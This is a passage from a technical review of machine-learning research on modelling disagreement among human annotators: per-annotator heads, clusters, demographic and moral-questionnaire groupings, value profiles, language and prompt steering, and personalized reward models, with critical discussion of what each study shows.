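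Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, made a similar comparison with human labels. They used 35,108 tweets on seven topics from a dataset in which 23 trained annotators had marked the moral values each tweet expressed. The categories were the five "moral foundations" of a psychological theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. For each foundation, an annotator could mark a virtue, a vice or neither.

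The researchers trained three versions of BERT-base. The first had no information about annotators. The second added a bias for each annotator and label to the shared scores, which took 69 numbers in total. The third gave each annotator a full head with separate weights on 256 shared features, or 771 numbers per person. The first version's F1 on individual annotators' labels provides the kind of baseline that the Gab results lacked. The table lists that F1 and the points each addition gained.

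| Foundation | F1 without annotator information | Gain from biases | Further gain from separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 56.3 | +6.4 | +10.2 |
| Authority | 57.3 | +7.3 | +6.7 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | +2.2 | +5.7 |
| Care | 67.4 | +2.8 | +4.9 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | +1.4 | +3.8 |

On average, the biases raised F1 by about 4 points and the separate weights added another 6, so about two-fifths of the benefit came from something like strictness. When Ren and colleagues replaced the learned biases with counts of how often each annotator used each label, the model did about as well. They argue that the learned biases still contain more information because they differ from the counts, but that difference is weak evidence if the predictions don't improve.

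This strictness also varies with the moral value being labelled. Two annotators who saw similar tweets both favoured the vice label for care, but on fairness one leaned towards the virtue label and the other away from it.

The other 6 points may not reflect moral priorities, because the annotators were reporting which values a tweet expressed, not whether they shared them. Someone who often marks "purity" may care strongly about purity or may have a broad idea of what the word covers. Some groups of annotators also had no tweets in common, so the weights could reflect labeling habits that suited the topics one group saw.

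The gains were largest for authority and purity. Ren and colleagues link this to evidence that people disagree more about authority, loyalty and purity than about care and fairness. But the baseline also scored lowest on authority and purity, which left more room to improve.

### Values in the text and values in the annotator

Ren and colleagues inferred each annotator's moral perspective from the labels alone. The dataset's creators had collected moral questionnaires and political views from the annotators, but Ren and colleagues did not have access to these data, so they could not check their interpretation.

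The study by Homayounirad and colleagues, in which separate models found disputed arguments better than heads did, has the same limitation. One argument in their dataset is that a multi-party system would bring in fresh ideas. One annotator might connect this with universalism, because such a system gives everyone an equal chance, and another with achievement and personal security. The researchers had no separate measure of the annotators' own values, and they acknowledge that some of the differences between annotators may be noise.

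The results also depended heavily on the value. The separate models' F1 for finding disputes ranged from 22 for dependability to 46 for achievement, and it was generally higher for values that annotators disputed more often. When both were given the annotator's number with the text, a much larger language model did no better than BERT (30 against 32). When predicting disputes directly, however, the larger model raised the score from 70 to 80. The difficulty therefore seems to be more in learning about individual annotators than in understanding the arguments.

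Parappan and Henao get closer to the reasons behind a label. They tested their method on demographic groups and also on ValuePrism, a dataset of about 31,000 situations with 218,000 labels such as "support" or "oppose". Each label comes with a short rationale that names a value, right or duty. The researchers grouped similar rationales into clusters. For each cluster, the model learns a list of numbers that it adds to the encoder's description of the situation. A psychologist chose the number of clusters by checking whether the cluster summaries were distinct. The duties formed three clusters, including one about compassion and one about preventing harm.

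With these clusters, the model reached an AUC of 0.76 on duties, compared with 0.71 without them and 0.69 for training on majority labels. In another version, GPT-4o assigned the rationales to ten basic values defined by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Experts approved 93% of a sample of 1,000 assignments, and the AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.80.

These gains are hard to interpret, because the rationale for a test label also determines which cluster the model uses to predict that label. A rationale about preventing harm probably makes "oppose" more likely before the model processes the situation. The method also groups labels instead of people, so it doesn't show that anyone applies the same values from one situation to the next. Parappan and Henao took the values in this experiment from explanations attached to the labels instead of measuring them independently.

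### Two tests for values

One good test would be to train a head on an annotator's labels for some topics, such as sport and immigration, and then use it to predict the same person's labels for a new topic, such as religion. Researchers would need to compare the head with a model given only the annotator's strictness, because a lenient person is likely to be lenient about religion too. Only the improvement over that model would count as evidence that the head had learned the annotator's priorities. The training posts would still have to test the relevant values, or the head would fail for the same reason as one trained only on C's labels for blasphemy.

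The most informative posts are those on which the annotator disagrees with the majority, because a model that always predicts the consensus gets all of them wrong. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) uses such disagreements to evaluate a system that simulates individual people from examples of their judgments. The system departed from the consensus about 12 to 15 percentage points more often when the person did than when the person did not. It had therefore learned something about the individual, but some of what it learned could be how strict the person is, since a strict annotator will tend to break with the majority on borderline cases.

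An experiment by Ren and colleagues indirectly suggests that what the heads learned may not carry over well to new topics. They ran all 23 heads on every tweet, averaged the predictions and compared the result with the aggregated labels. The model with separate weights did much worse than the one with only biases. Ren and colleagues attribute this to heads making predictions for tweets their annotators had never seen, possibly on very different topics. But nobody knows how those annotators would have labelled the unseen tweets, and an average of 23 people can differ from the verdict of the three or four who judged a tweet. The researchers could test transfer to new topics more directly by leaving out one of the seven topics during training and using annotators who had worked on several.

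*Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that demographic information gave language models a small but consistent advantage in predicting the labels of annotators they had already trained on, but a negligible one for new annotators. The models had probably used the information to recognise individuals and learned little about what people in a group tend to value.

The other test is to compare the heads with a separate values questionnaire. Annotators would fill it in before labelling, and the researchers would keep the answers out of training. If the heads capture values, people who score high on purity should tend to have heads whose predictions respond more strongly to blasphemy, even after adjusting for strictness.

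Some evidence suggests that questionnaire answers predict human labels in this way. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analysed four datasets of harmful language and estimated each annotator's general strictness separately. In two of them, no characteristic such as age or gender had a clear effect by itself, although an earlier analysis of one of these datasets had found such effects without adjusting for strictness. In D3CODE, a dataset with annotators from many countries, the score for "care" on a moral questionnaire did have a clear effect. This effect appeared in both halves when the researchers split the annotators at random. Only about half of all the effects they found did.

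This links questionnaires to labels, but not yet to what a head has learned from those labels. Both tests would be needed, because each partly makes up for the other's weakness. An annotator who always misses sarcasm will also miss it on new topics, so a head could pass the first test by learning that consistent misreading. A questionnaire avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how someone reads the posts, but it requires people to answer honestly and to understand the questions in the same way across countries.

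## Clusters, demographic groups and cultures as units

Training a separate head for each annotator requires many labels from each one, which large datasets rarely have. *Dealing with Disagreements* mentions one dataset with more than 1,400 annotators and another with more than 8,000, and warns that training so many heads could take too much computation.

Computation has turned out to be the smaller problem. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trained 5,002 heads on one shared encoder. Together the heads have about 7.7 million parameters, 6% of the encoder's 125 million. A training run took about three and a half hours on a single consumer graphics card.

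The shortage of labels is harder to fix. Those 5,002 people labelled 22 comments each on average, compared with about 4,800 per person in the Gab data. With a quarter of the labels set aside for testing, a typical head had about 17 examples to learn from. That may be enough to tell a strict annotator from a lenient one, but it is very little evidence about anyone's priorities.

As a remedy, *Dealing with Disagreements* proposes, but doesn't test, clustering annotators who agree with each other, merging their labels into one label per text, and giving each cluster a head. If Orlikowski and colleagues had sorted their annotators into six clusters, each head would have had up to 18,600 labels on average. But merging labels requires another vote within each cluster, which overrides dissenting members just as the original majority vote did. How often it overrides them depends on how alike the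 members are.

### Three ways to form a group

A platform can group people by how they label, by how they answer a moral questionnaire, or by a category such as country, age or gender. These methods can produce different groups, as in this example with four invented annotators. The purity score is a questionnaire score on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Annotator | Country | Purity score | Joke about a saint | Parody of a prayer | Personal insult | Greeting |
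|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Turkey | 4.6 | offensive | offensive | offensive | fine |
| Q | Turkey | 1.9 | fine | fine | offensive | fine |
| R | United States | 4.4 | fine | fine | offensive | fine |
| S | United States | 2.1 | offensive | offensive | offensive | fine |

Four people, P, Q, R and S, can form two pairs in only three ways, and each method of grouping them gives a different one. Grouping by country pairs P with Q and R with S. Grouping by the questionnaire pairs P with R and Q with S, and grouping by the labels pairs P with S and Q with R.

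These people's views are all consistent. R dislikes the religious jokes as much as P does, but thinks a post is offensive only if it attacks somebody. S has no strong feelings about purity, but flags the jokes because they could hurt believers.

A head for Turkey would have to fit opposite labels from P and Q on two of the four posts, and a head for people with high purity scores would have the same problem with P and R. A head for P and S would fit perfectly, but the platform couldn't tell which new users it suits until they had labelled some posts. It could also fail on a new topic, since an obscene joke that mentions no religion might bother P but not S.

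### Heads for annotators who label alike

Belay and colleagues tested cluster heads on 15 of their datasets. They measured agreement between each pair of annotators on the texts both had labelled, using metrics such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. They used 1 minus the agreement as the distance between two annotators and grouped the annotators with k-means, which sorts items into a fixed number of clusters around central points. The majority label within each cluster became that cluster's label.

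Every dataset had three clusters except one, which had five. These numbers were based on how many people labelled each text and a preference for odd numbers to avoid ties. They are not estimates of how many distinct perspectives the annotators had.

The table averages the F1 scores, again measured against majority labels, for the models with a shared encoder and separate heads.

| Datasets | Majority-label model | One head per annotator | One head per cluster |
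|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 52.7 | 57.2 | 64.1 |
| Without three sentiment datasets | 57.5 | 63.9 | 65.4 |

Cluster heads beat the majority-label model on all 15 datasets and the per-annotator heads on 11. Most of the average gain over per-annotator heads comes from three sentiment datasets, in Moroccan Arabic, Nigerian Pidgin and Mozambican Portuguese, where the per-annotator heads scored between 25 and 33 and the cluster heads between 52 and 63. Scores as low as 25 suggest that training failed, and clustering seems to have prevented that. On the other 12 datasets, the average gain was about 1.5 points.

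Larger training sets per head could explain the gain even if the members of a cluster share no perspective. Belay and colleagues report no comparison with random groups of the same sizes, which would be needed to rule this out. The scores also measure agreement with majority labels, so they are weak evidence of whether a minority view survived. In the Nigerian Pidgin data, one of the three clusters had labels for only 1,266 of about 11,200 training texts. Its head had one vote in three on every test text, which may give a small group more influence or only add votes from a poorly trained head.

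The largest pool in these experiments had 82 annotators. With thousands of annotators, clustering by labels has a more basic problem, because most pairs have no texts in common. Nearly every comment in the data that Orlikowski and colleagues used has five labels, which gives ten pairs of people who can be compared. The comments create about 224,000 such pairs in total, out of 12.5 million possible pairs, so at least 98% of pairs never labelled the same comment.

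Belay and colleagues list as an open problem how to handle annotators who have labeled no texts in common. This complicates the 2021 proposal, which recommends clusters for the datasets where agreement is hardest to measure. A platform that collects its own data could avoid the problem by having every annotator label the same few dozen posts.

### Moral clusters across 21 countries

People don't need to label the same posts to be grouped by questionnaire. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) collected data for this kind of grouping in *D3CODE*. They had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate English social media comments from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", and divided the countries into eight regions, such as Latin America and Western Europe. Each person rated 40 comments, and each of the 4,554 comments received ratings from at least three people per region. Three of the researchers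 also wrote the 2021 proposal.

The team chose comments that were likely to divide people. Half had middling toxicity scores in earlier datasets, 40% mentioned a gender, sexual orientation or religion, and 10% expressed a moral sentiment. Half of the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, and the others relied on their own.

Afterwards, everyone completed the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Its 36 statements measure six concerns: care, equality, proportionality (rewards that match merit), authority, loyalty and purity. One statement about care is "Everyone should try to comfort people who are going through something hard". Davani and colleagues ran k-means on the six scores and chose six clusters.

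The clusters cross national borders, but their members are not spread evenly across regions. People in one cluster agreed most with the statements on all six concerns, and most of them lived in the Indian, Sub-Saharan African and Arab regions. People in the smallest cluster agreed least with the statements on most concerns and came mostly from Western Europe, Oceania and the Sinosphere, the region that includes China. Each of the other four clusters had a different mix of regions.

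These two clusters differ in how much their members agreed with the statements overall. The difference could reflect stronger moral convictions, or only a habit of choosing "agree" on surveys. Someone who endorses all six concerns equally strongly has revealed little about which matters most to them. Subtracting each person's average from their scores before clustering would help separate their priorities from this habit.

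Davani and colleagues tested whether region or moral cluster better identifies people who give similar labels. They divided the agreement within each group by the group's agreement with everyone else, so a ratio above 1 means that members agree with each other more than with outsiders. Six of the eight regions had ratios significantly above 1, from 1.15 for Latin America and Oceania to 1.36 for Sub-Saharan Africa, but only three of these remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

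Only one moral cluster passed the same test, but its ratio of 1.46 was the highest of any group. The cluster that agreed least with the questionnaire had a ratio of 0.75, meaning that its members agreed more with outsiders than with each other, even though they rejected the same moral statements.

Even within the distinctive regions, people agreed little with each other. Agreement within regions ranged from 0.09 to 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Choosing divisive comments lowers these figures, but those are also the comments for which a moderation model matters most.

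Majority votes can hide disagreement within a region. One comment blames feminism for transgender athletes and students. By majority vote, raters judged it offensive in the Arab, Latin American, North American and Oceanian samples and not offensive in the other four. With as few as three raters per region, one person's answer can decide the region's majority.

### What a head for a country would learn

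*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper, measures how much of the variation lies between countries. The same four people wrote it and *D3CODE*, and both report the same numbers of participants, countries, regions and comments. The two papers almost certainly analyse the same dataset, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating was 1.19 in the Arab region and 1.13 in Latin America, but 0.80 in Oceania and the Sinosphere. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, and the differences persisted after adjustments for age, gender or social status.

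Countries within a region can also differ. Participants in China gave an average rating below 0.6, the lowest of any country, which pulled down the figure for the Sinosphere. Davani and colleagues suggest local norms as a possible reason, but note that more than two-thirds of the Chinese participants were between 30 and 50 years old, compared with less than half elsewhere. A head trained on these ratings would reflect the sample's age profile as well as any national norm.

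Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, far more than differences between countries (2.9%) or regions (0.7%). The rest presumably came from the comments themselves and from unexplained variation.

This is strong evidence against using a country's head to represent each of its residents, but weaker evidence against country heads in general, for two reasons. The percentages seem to describe how high people's ratings are on average, which is a form of strictness. If people in two countries are equally strict but object to different things, the country share stays small, although two heads could learn the difference. A platform may also want to know only what most people in a country would accept, for example to set one public rule there. That question is still meaningful when individuals vary, but many residents will disagree with the answer.

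Moral concerns show a similar difference between individual and country effects. Davani and colleagues divided each participant's care and purity scores into the country's average and the person's deviation from it. People who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For purity, the increase was 0.05 points. Neither country average had a significant effect.

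National differences in care may also matter, but the study covered too few countries to tell. The estimated effect of the country average was 0.27, almost twice the individual effect, with a p-value of 0.087. The study had thousands of people but only 21 countries, so it could measure individual effects much more precisely.

All the comments were in English, and only people who reported being fluent could take part. These participants may differ from other people in their countries, and they did not judge insults in local languages. The dataset covers 21 countries but not Turkey, so a platform could not use it to train a head for Turkish values.

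### The ecological fallacy and a test with shuffled groups

The ecological fallacy, which is treating a group's average as a guide to each member, is a risk even when groups really differ. Suppose 55% of people in one country flag a post and 45% in another do. A study with enough participants will find a statistically significant difference, but predictions of whether each person flags the post based on country alone will be right only 55% of the time.

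Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether adding demographic groups improves a model that already has a separate head for each annotator. They used 111,780 labels from 5,002 annotators on 22,360 English comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. The original toxicity ratings ran from 0 to 4. The researchers counted ratings of 2 or more as toxic, which made 70% of the labels toxic.

Between the encoder and the heads they inserted a group layer, which all annotators in a group share. It turns the encoder's 768 numbers into 768 new ones by multiplying them by a matrix G and adding constants c. The annotator's own head then works on the result. The group layers are linear, so the two steps amount to a single one:

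Wⱼ(Ghᵢ + c) + bⱼ = (WⱼG)hᵢ + (Wⱼc + bⱼ)

The right-hand side has the form of an ordinary head, so a group layer cannot represent any judgment that a personal head couldn't represent alone. It could still help by letting each person's head learn from the labels of others in the same group, which should be valuable when each person has only about 17 labels.

The researchers built separate models for gender, age, education and sexual orientation. They also trained a control in which they shuffled people among the groups and kept the group sizes roughly the same. The control has as many parameters as the real version, but its groups have no demographic meaning. The table gives F1 scores on individual labels for some of the groups.

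| Group | Annotators | Personal heads only | Real groups added | Shuffled groups added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 2,450 | 62.23 | 62.25 | 62.41 |
| Men | 2,116 | 68.00 | 67.66 | 67.63 |
| Nonbinary | 23 | 56.33 | 56.80 | 58.00 |
| Aged 18–24 | 489 | 59.39 | 60.44 | 60.52 |
| Aged 65 or older | 119 | 63.34 | 64.70 | 62.77 |
| Master's degree | 642 | 69.71 | 69.58 | 69.45 |
| Below high school | 25 | 58.28 | 62.12 | 60.17 |

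The group layers gave no significant gain over personal heads alone or over shuffled groups. The score for the youngest annotators rose by about one point with real age groups, but it rose just as much with shuffled ones. Without that control, the rise could have been mistaken for a benefit of grouping by age.

The scores are precise enough to rule out a big benefit for large groups such as women and men, but not for small groups. The nonbinary annotators' scores varied by six to seven points (one standard deviation) across repetitions, so the experiment could have missed a substantial gain. The results are least informative about these annotators, whom a majority vote is most likely to override.

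The only model in the study that gives everyone the same answer marks every comment as toxic and scores about 41. The study therefore can't show how much the personal heads themselves learned from so few labels.

Orlikowski and colleagues list other limits. All the annotators lived in the United States, so the result doesn't cover differences between countries or cultures. Each model used one attribute at a time, although being a man may mean something different depending on education. The encoder, RoBERTa-base, is small. The comments covered toxicity in general, but group differences might matter more for comments about those groups.

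### Combined attributes and a larger model

The same four researchers and two colleagues removed two of these limits in *Beyond Demographics*. They trained Llama 3 8B, a language model with about 64 times as many parameters as RoBERTa-base, and gave it each annotator's age, gender, race and education together. The data contained 147,297 labels from 2,614 people on five tasks: judging intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations.

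The team compared four versions of the input: the text alone, the text with the four attributes, the text with a number identifying the annotator, and the text with both. For annotators the model had trained on, the number helped much more than the attributes, and adding the attributes to the number made no substantial difference. The 2023 finding therefore held with a larger model and combined attributes, though the data again covered only people in the United States.

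Attributes alone helped slightly, mostly for annotators whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data. They gave no consistent gain for annotators with common combinations, so the researchers think the model was recognising individuals.

### Whether groups help when a person's labels are missing

These results could mean that demographic groups are useless for predicting labels, or only that groups add nothing once a model has someone's own labels but are useful before then. Orlikowski and colleagues allow for the second reading, since group averages can serve as a starting estimate for an individual.

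If the milder reading were right, demographic attributes should help most with new annotators, but *Beyond Demographics* found a negligible gain in that case. So this reading, too, has little support for broad demographic categories within the United States.

The stronger reading still goes too far. *Beyond Demographics* cites a conflicting 2023 study in which Fleisig, Abebe and Klein found that demographic information improved predictions of individual ratings, while annotator ID numbers made them less accurate than predictions from the text alone. Neither study by Orlikowski's team compared countries, and people in different countries differ in how readily they call a comment offensive.

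The variance shares from *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* allow a rough estimate of what a country is worth as a starting point. Individual, national and regional differences together account for 43.1% of the variance, and the remaining 56.9% can count as noise. Knowing a person's country and region removes 3.6 of the 43.1 points, or about 8% of the uncertainty about how strict that person is. If the variation is roughly normal, n labels from the person remove this share:

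43.1n / (43.1n + 56.9)

One label removes 43% of the uncertainty and five remove 79%. So knowing a stranger's country is useful, but a single answer from that stranger is about five times as informative.

Scores on a moral questionnaire may be a weak substitute for missing labels, even though the questionnaire measures values directly. Kumar and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, gave three language models people's scores on the same moral questionnaire and asked the models to predict which of two actions each person had chosen in a moral dilemma. The dilemmas were in six languages. The scores helped more than the person's cultural values, self-description or past choices, but the predictions were still not significantly better than chance. The models were small and had not been trained on the task, so a trained model could do better.

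A new user would also have to respond to the questionnaire's 36 statements, whereas rating five posts takes a minute or two. Those ratings would show how strict the user is more reliably than the user's country would. They would show much less about the user's priorities, because five posts can't cover blasphemy, insults, swearing and everything else that people weigh differently.

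## Other ways to tell a shared model whose values to apply

A prediction head works only for a person or group whose labels were used in training, and it can only output a label. These limits matter to a global platform because it gains users who have never labelled anything, and it may run a chatbot, which has to write an answer instead of choosing between "fine" and "offensive". The platform could freeze the encoder and train a new head for each new user, but it would need enough labels from that person to set about 1,500 weights.

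Other methods keep the shared model and change its input by adding a code that stands for the annotator, a demographic profile, a written statement of values, or an instruction in the prompt. A router that switches between adapters also works for chatbots, but this approach is a form of separate training.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, call the goal of such methods "steerable pluralism", meaning that a model responds faithfully when someone conditions it on a particular perspective, group, role or value. A change in the model's answer does not show that the new answer is faithful. For example, if a prompt mentions that the user lives in Turkey, a model may switch its verdict on the OK emoji because of a stereotype. Only a comparison with the judgments of people in Turkey can show whether the switch was right.

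### Annotator codes and vectors

The simplest code is a made-up word for each annotator, which the developer adds to every text. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and training adjusts the list for D's code using D's labels. The encoder processes the code along with the text, so the code can change how the encoder represents the post. Unlike a head, D's code could make that representation reflect whether the OK emoji is a greeting or a taunt.

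Codes have done better than heads in direct comparisons. *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* (2024) tested both on seven datasets and scored them on individual annotators' labels. Codes scored higher on all seven, by 1.9 to 6.2 points of F1, and averaged 73.0 to the heads' 68.4. Codes also did better in the small study by Homayounirad and colleagues.

A developer can also add the annotator's information after the encoder. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) proposed AART, which learns a vector for each annotator and combines it with the encoder's representation of the text. As *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (2025) explains, part of AART's loss pulls together the vectors of annotators with similar perspectives, so an annotator who has given few labels can benefit from the labels of similar annotators.

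The way a model combines the two lists affects what it can learn. Suppose it simply adds annotator j's vector aⱼ to the text's numbers hᵢ and passes the sum to one linear layer:

W(hᵢ + aⱼ) + b = Whᵢ + (Waⱼ + b)

The annotator now affects only the constant in brackets, so the model can represent how strict an annotator is but not what they prioritize. To capture priorities, the annotator's vector has to interact with the text. *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* describes another method, in which the weight on the annotator's vector depends on the sentence and the result then goes through further layers.

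Before the platform can use a code or a vector for a new person, it has to collect labels from that person and learn the numbers from those labels, just as it would for a new head.

### Demographic profiles and written values

A demographic profile requires no labels from the new user. The developer writes the person's age, gender, country or education into the input, and the model can respond to combinations that were not in its training data. However, *Beyond Demographics* found a negligible gain in accuracy for new annotators, and a later study by Google DeepMind and the University of Washington had mostly the same result.

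*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared demographic profiles with written descriptions of people's values. Demographics gave a small and mostly insignificant improvement, except on a survey of political opinions in the United States, where knowing someone's political affiliation helped a lot.

The idea of giving a model values in words is slightly older. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a model called Kaleido. Given a situation and a named value, right or duty, Kaleido predicts whether the value is relevant and whether it supports or opposes the action. If the situation is lying to protect a friend's feelings, honesty opposes the lie and the friend's well-being supports it. Kaleido can also suggest values by generating 100 candidates, then dropping the irrelevant ones and the near-duplicates.

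Anyone can type in a value that no annotator ever mentioned, so Kaleido isn't limited to a fixed list of people. But it doesn't determine whether honesty or the friend's feelings should take priority. That depends on how much a person cares about each, which the platform would still have to find out.

Kaleido also learned from GPT-4 rather than from people. GPT-4 wrote the values, explanations and "support" or "oppose" labels in Kaleido's training data, ValuePrism, which Parappan and Henao later used to test their clusters. All three human annotators accepted 91% of the values and 87% of the labels. The researchers also asked 613 people from varied social backgrounds whether they agreed with the values, and found no significant differences between groups. However, all 613 lived in the United States, so a platform with users in Turkey or Indonesia can't rely much on this result.

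Value profiles connect the written values to a particular person. One language model reads some of the person's ratings and writes a short description of the values that might explain them. A second model uses this profile to predict how the person would rate a new text. In one example, the question was whether choosing not to get a vaccine is moral. The second model gave "moral" a probability of 92% when the profile stressed individual liberty, and gave "immoral" 94% when the profile put the collective good first.

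Sorensen and colleagues trained the second model on half of the raters and tested it on the other half. They measured the usable information in a profile by how much it lowers the average penalty for wrong predictions. For example, suppose the average penalty is 0.70 without any information about the rater, 0.50 with the rater's earlier ratings, and 0.55 with only the profile. The ratings lower the penalty by 0.20 and the profile lowers it by 0.15, so the profile keeps 75% of the usable information in the ratings.

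On each of the four large datasets, the real profiles kept more than 70% of what the model could extract from the earlier ratings, though not of everything that makes people differ. The ratings themselves always predicted better than the profile. In one of the four datasets, ValuePrism, the researchers treated each value as if it were a rater, so the evidence about people comes from the other three.

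The profiles may describe strictness more than priorities, despite their wording. The researchers sorted raters into clusters that shared a profile. In a dataset of toxic chatbot conversations, just two clusters kept 60% of the usable information, more than the raters' countries provided. One cluster's profile described a "high tolerance for offensive language", and the other's described sensitivity to potential harm. A platform could get much of that benefit by using one toxicity score with two cut-offs. The profiles for four clusters were more specific and included phrases such as "context and intent matter".

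A new person may also have to supply a lot of ratings. Raters gave about 43 each in the hate speech data, 73 in the opinion survey and 400 in the chatbot data, and on average about half of these went into the profile. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, letting people write or correct their own profiles instead. They acknowledge that several different values can explain the same ratings and that the first model may pick one arbitrarily. Letting people write or correct their profiles would help with this, because they often know which explanation is right.

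### Steering by language and by prompt

The easiest way to condition a large language model is to write the country or the values into the prompt. A platform might not need to do that if the model could infer the values from the user's language. A question in Hindi would then get an answer that suits Hindi speakers.

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 13 models with up to 70 billion parameters, including recent Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 models. One benchmark was Kumar and Jurgens's set of moral dilemmas, with people's majority judgments in each of the six languages.

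| Language of the dilemma and the judgments | F1 |
|---|---|
| English | 75 |
| Spanish | 63 |
| Chinese | 62 |
| Russian | 57 |
| Arabic | 47 |
| Hindi | 32 |

The prompt's language clearly changes the models' verdicts, but often doesn't move them towards the views of the people who speak it. The score for Hindi is so low that values are unlikely to be the whole explanation. On a two-way question with evenly split answers, a model that gave the same answer every time would score about 33, so some of the models may have handled the Hindi prompts badly.

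Other results in the paper are harder to explain by language skills. On a benchmark with judgments from Chinese annotators, the models did best in Russian, with Chinese close behind. Farid and colleagues also analysed the explanations of one of the best models, Qwen 3.5 27B. The most common type of reasoning was about overall consequences in five of the six languages and about duties in Hindi. Concern for care predicted the models' verdicts in four languages on translated dilemmas, but in none on dilemmas that people had written in those languages. These patterns should be more stable if a user's language led the models to apply the values of that language's speakers.

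Describing people in the prompt works only a little better if the description is demographic. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) took 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum, with an average of 32 human verdicts each. They asked ten language models for the same number of verdicts on each dilemma, then compared the shares of human and model verdicts that rated the behaviour acceptable. If the share is 60% for people and 85% for a model, the gap is 0.25.

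The best single models, three from OpenAI, had the same average gap. The gap was small when nearly everyone agreed and rose to about 0.34 when people were close to evenly split. For an even split, a gap of 0.34 means the model gave the same verdict 84% of the time. Models told to answer as forum members of a given age and gender had an average gap of about 0.28, no better than the best models without these personas. The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

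Russo and colleagues got a much larger improvement by putting values into the prompt. They extracted the values that people mention in their explanations, which gave 60 categories, such as autonomy and honesty. Then they estimated how often people appeal to each value on each topic. They again used partial pooling, mixing the topic's counts with the counts for the whole forum so that rare topics didn't produce extreme results. Each time the model judged a dilemma, they put a new sample of values from the topic's distribution into the prompt. Agreement with the human distribution improved by 64.3%.

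This method reproduces the spread of opinion in one online community, which is a different goal from serving a particular person or culture. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of the same size choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' shares still predicts the overall share of 50% perfectly. A platform that wants to know what people in Turkey think needs a model that predicts each group's share correctly.

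Training seems to work better than prompting for matching a model to a country's values, at least with small models. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) turned answers from an international values survey into about 500,000 invented comparisons between two chatbot replies. They then trained a separate version of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for each of India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. To test these versions, they used each country's scores on nine cultural dimensions from a different study, of business managers.

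The trained versions consistently came closer to those scores than the same model with the country's name in the prompt. They also came closer than the model did when the prompt listed the country's nine scores, which amounts to giving it the answers. The small model evidently couldn't turn a score for something like attitudes to performance into advice about who should get a bonus. Larger models may be better at that, so a platform should test them before paying for training.

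### Reward models with weights for each user

Developers can apply the idea behind prediction heads to chatbots by using a reward model, which scores written answers. They train the reward model on comparisons in which people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. They then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly, or have it write several and keep the one with the highest score.

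An ordinary reward model gives an answer the same score whoever asked for it. To personalise the score, a developer can split the model into a shared part and a small set of weights for each user:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. The shared network φ describes the answer with a list of features, and w_u lists how much user u cares about each one. The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. φ corresponds to the encoder and w_u to the head. The probability that u prefers answer y to answer y′ is σ(r_u(x, y) − r_u(x, y′)), where σ converts the difference in scores into a probability, which is 50% when the scores are equal.

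Suppose someone asks for a joke to tell at a family party, and φ has only two features, humour and respect for religion. Mia's weights are (1, 0.5) and Tom's are (0.5, 1).

| Answer | Humour | Respect | Mia's score | Tom's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke about a saint | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Joke about the weather | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |

Mia's and Tom's scores rank the two jokes in opposite orders. Mia's score for the joke about the saint is 1 higher than her score for the other, so she should choose it 73% of the time, and Tom should choose it 27% of the time. A reward model without personal weights, trained on equal numbers of their choices, would score the two jokes the same, so it couldn't predict which one either of them prefers.

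A new user needs only a new w_u. The developer freezes φ, asks the user to pick the better answer in some pairs, and fits w_u to those choices. With 32 features, w_u has 32 numbers to fit.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated users. Each user either liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. The model was not told what these properties were and had to learn its own features. After ten comparisons from a new user, it predicted that user's other choices about 70% of the time. The large models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better than chance when given the same ten comparisons in a prompt. With 30 comparisons, the personal weights also picked better answers than an ordinary reward model did when choosing from a pool of up to 40 chatbot-written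 answers.

In one comparison in that paper, Barreto and colleagues fitted personal weights on top of an ordinary reward model, which had learned its features without data on who made each choice. This did no better than using no personal weights. The result matters for training the shared part, because features that describe the average preference can leave out whatever people disagree about, and new weights can't restore it.

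The paper also works out how a developer should spend a fixed budget for training data. If m people each make n comparisons, the error in estimating how well a model will do on the whole population is roughly proportional to

√((V_within / n + V_between) / m)

V_within measures how much the model's loss varies from one comparison to the next for the same person, and V_between measures how much the average loss varies between people. More comparisons per person shrink only the V_within term, while more people shrink both terms. If both variances are 1, asking 1,000 people for one comparison each gives an error about seven times smaller than asking ten people for 100 each. Using heads gives a developer reason to do the opposite and collect thousands of labels from a few annotators. The formula applies to training the shared part, and fitting a particular user's weights still takes several comparisons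 from that user.

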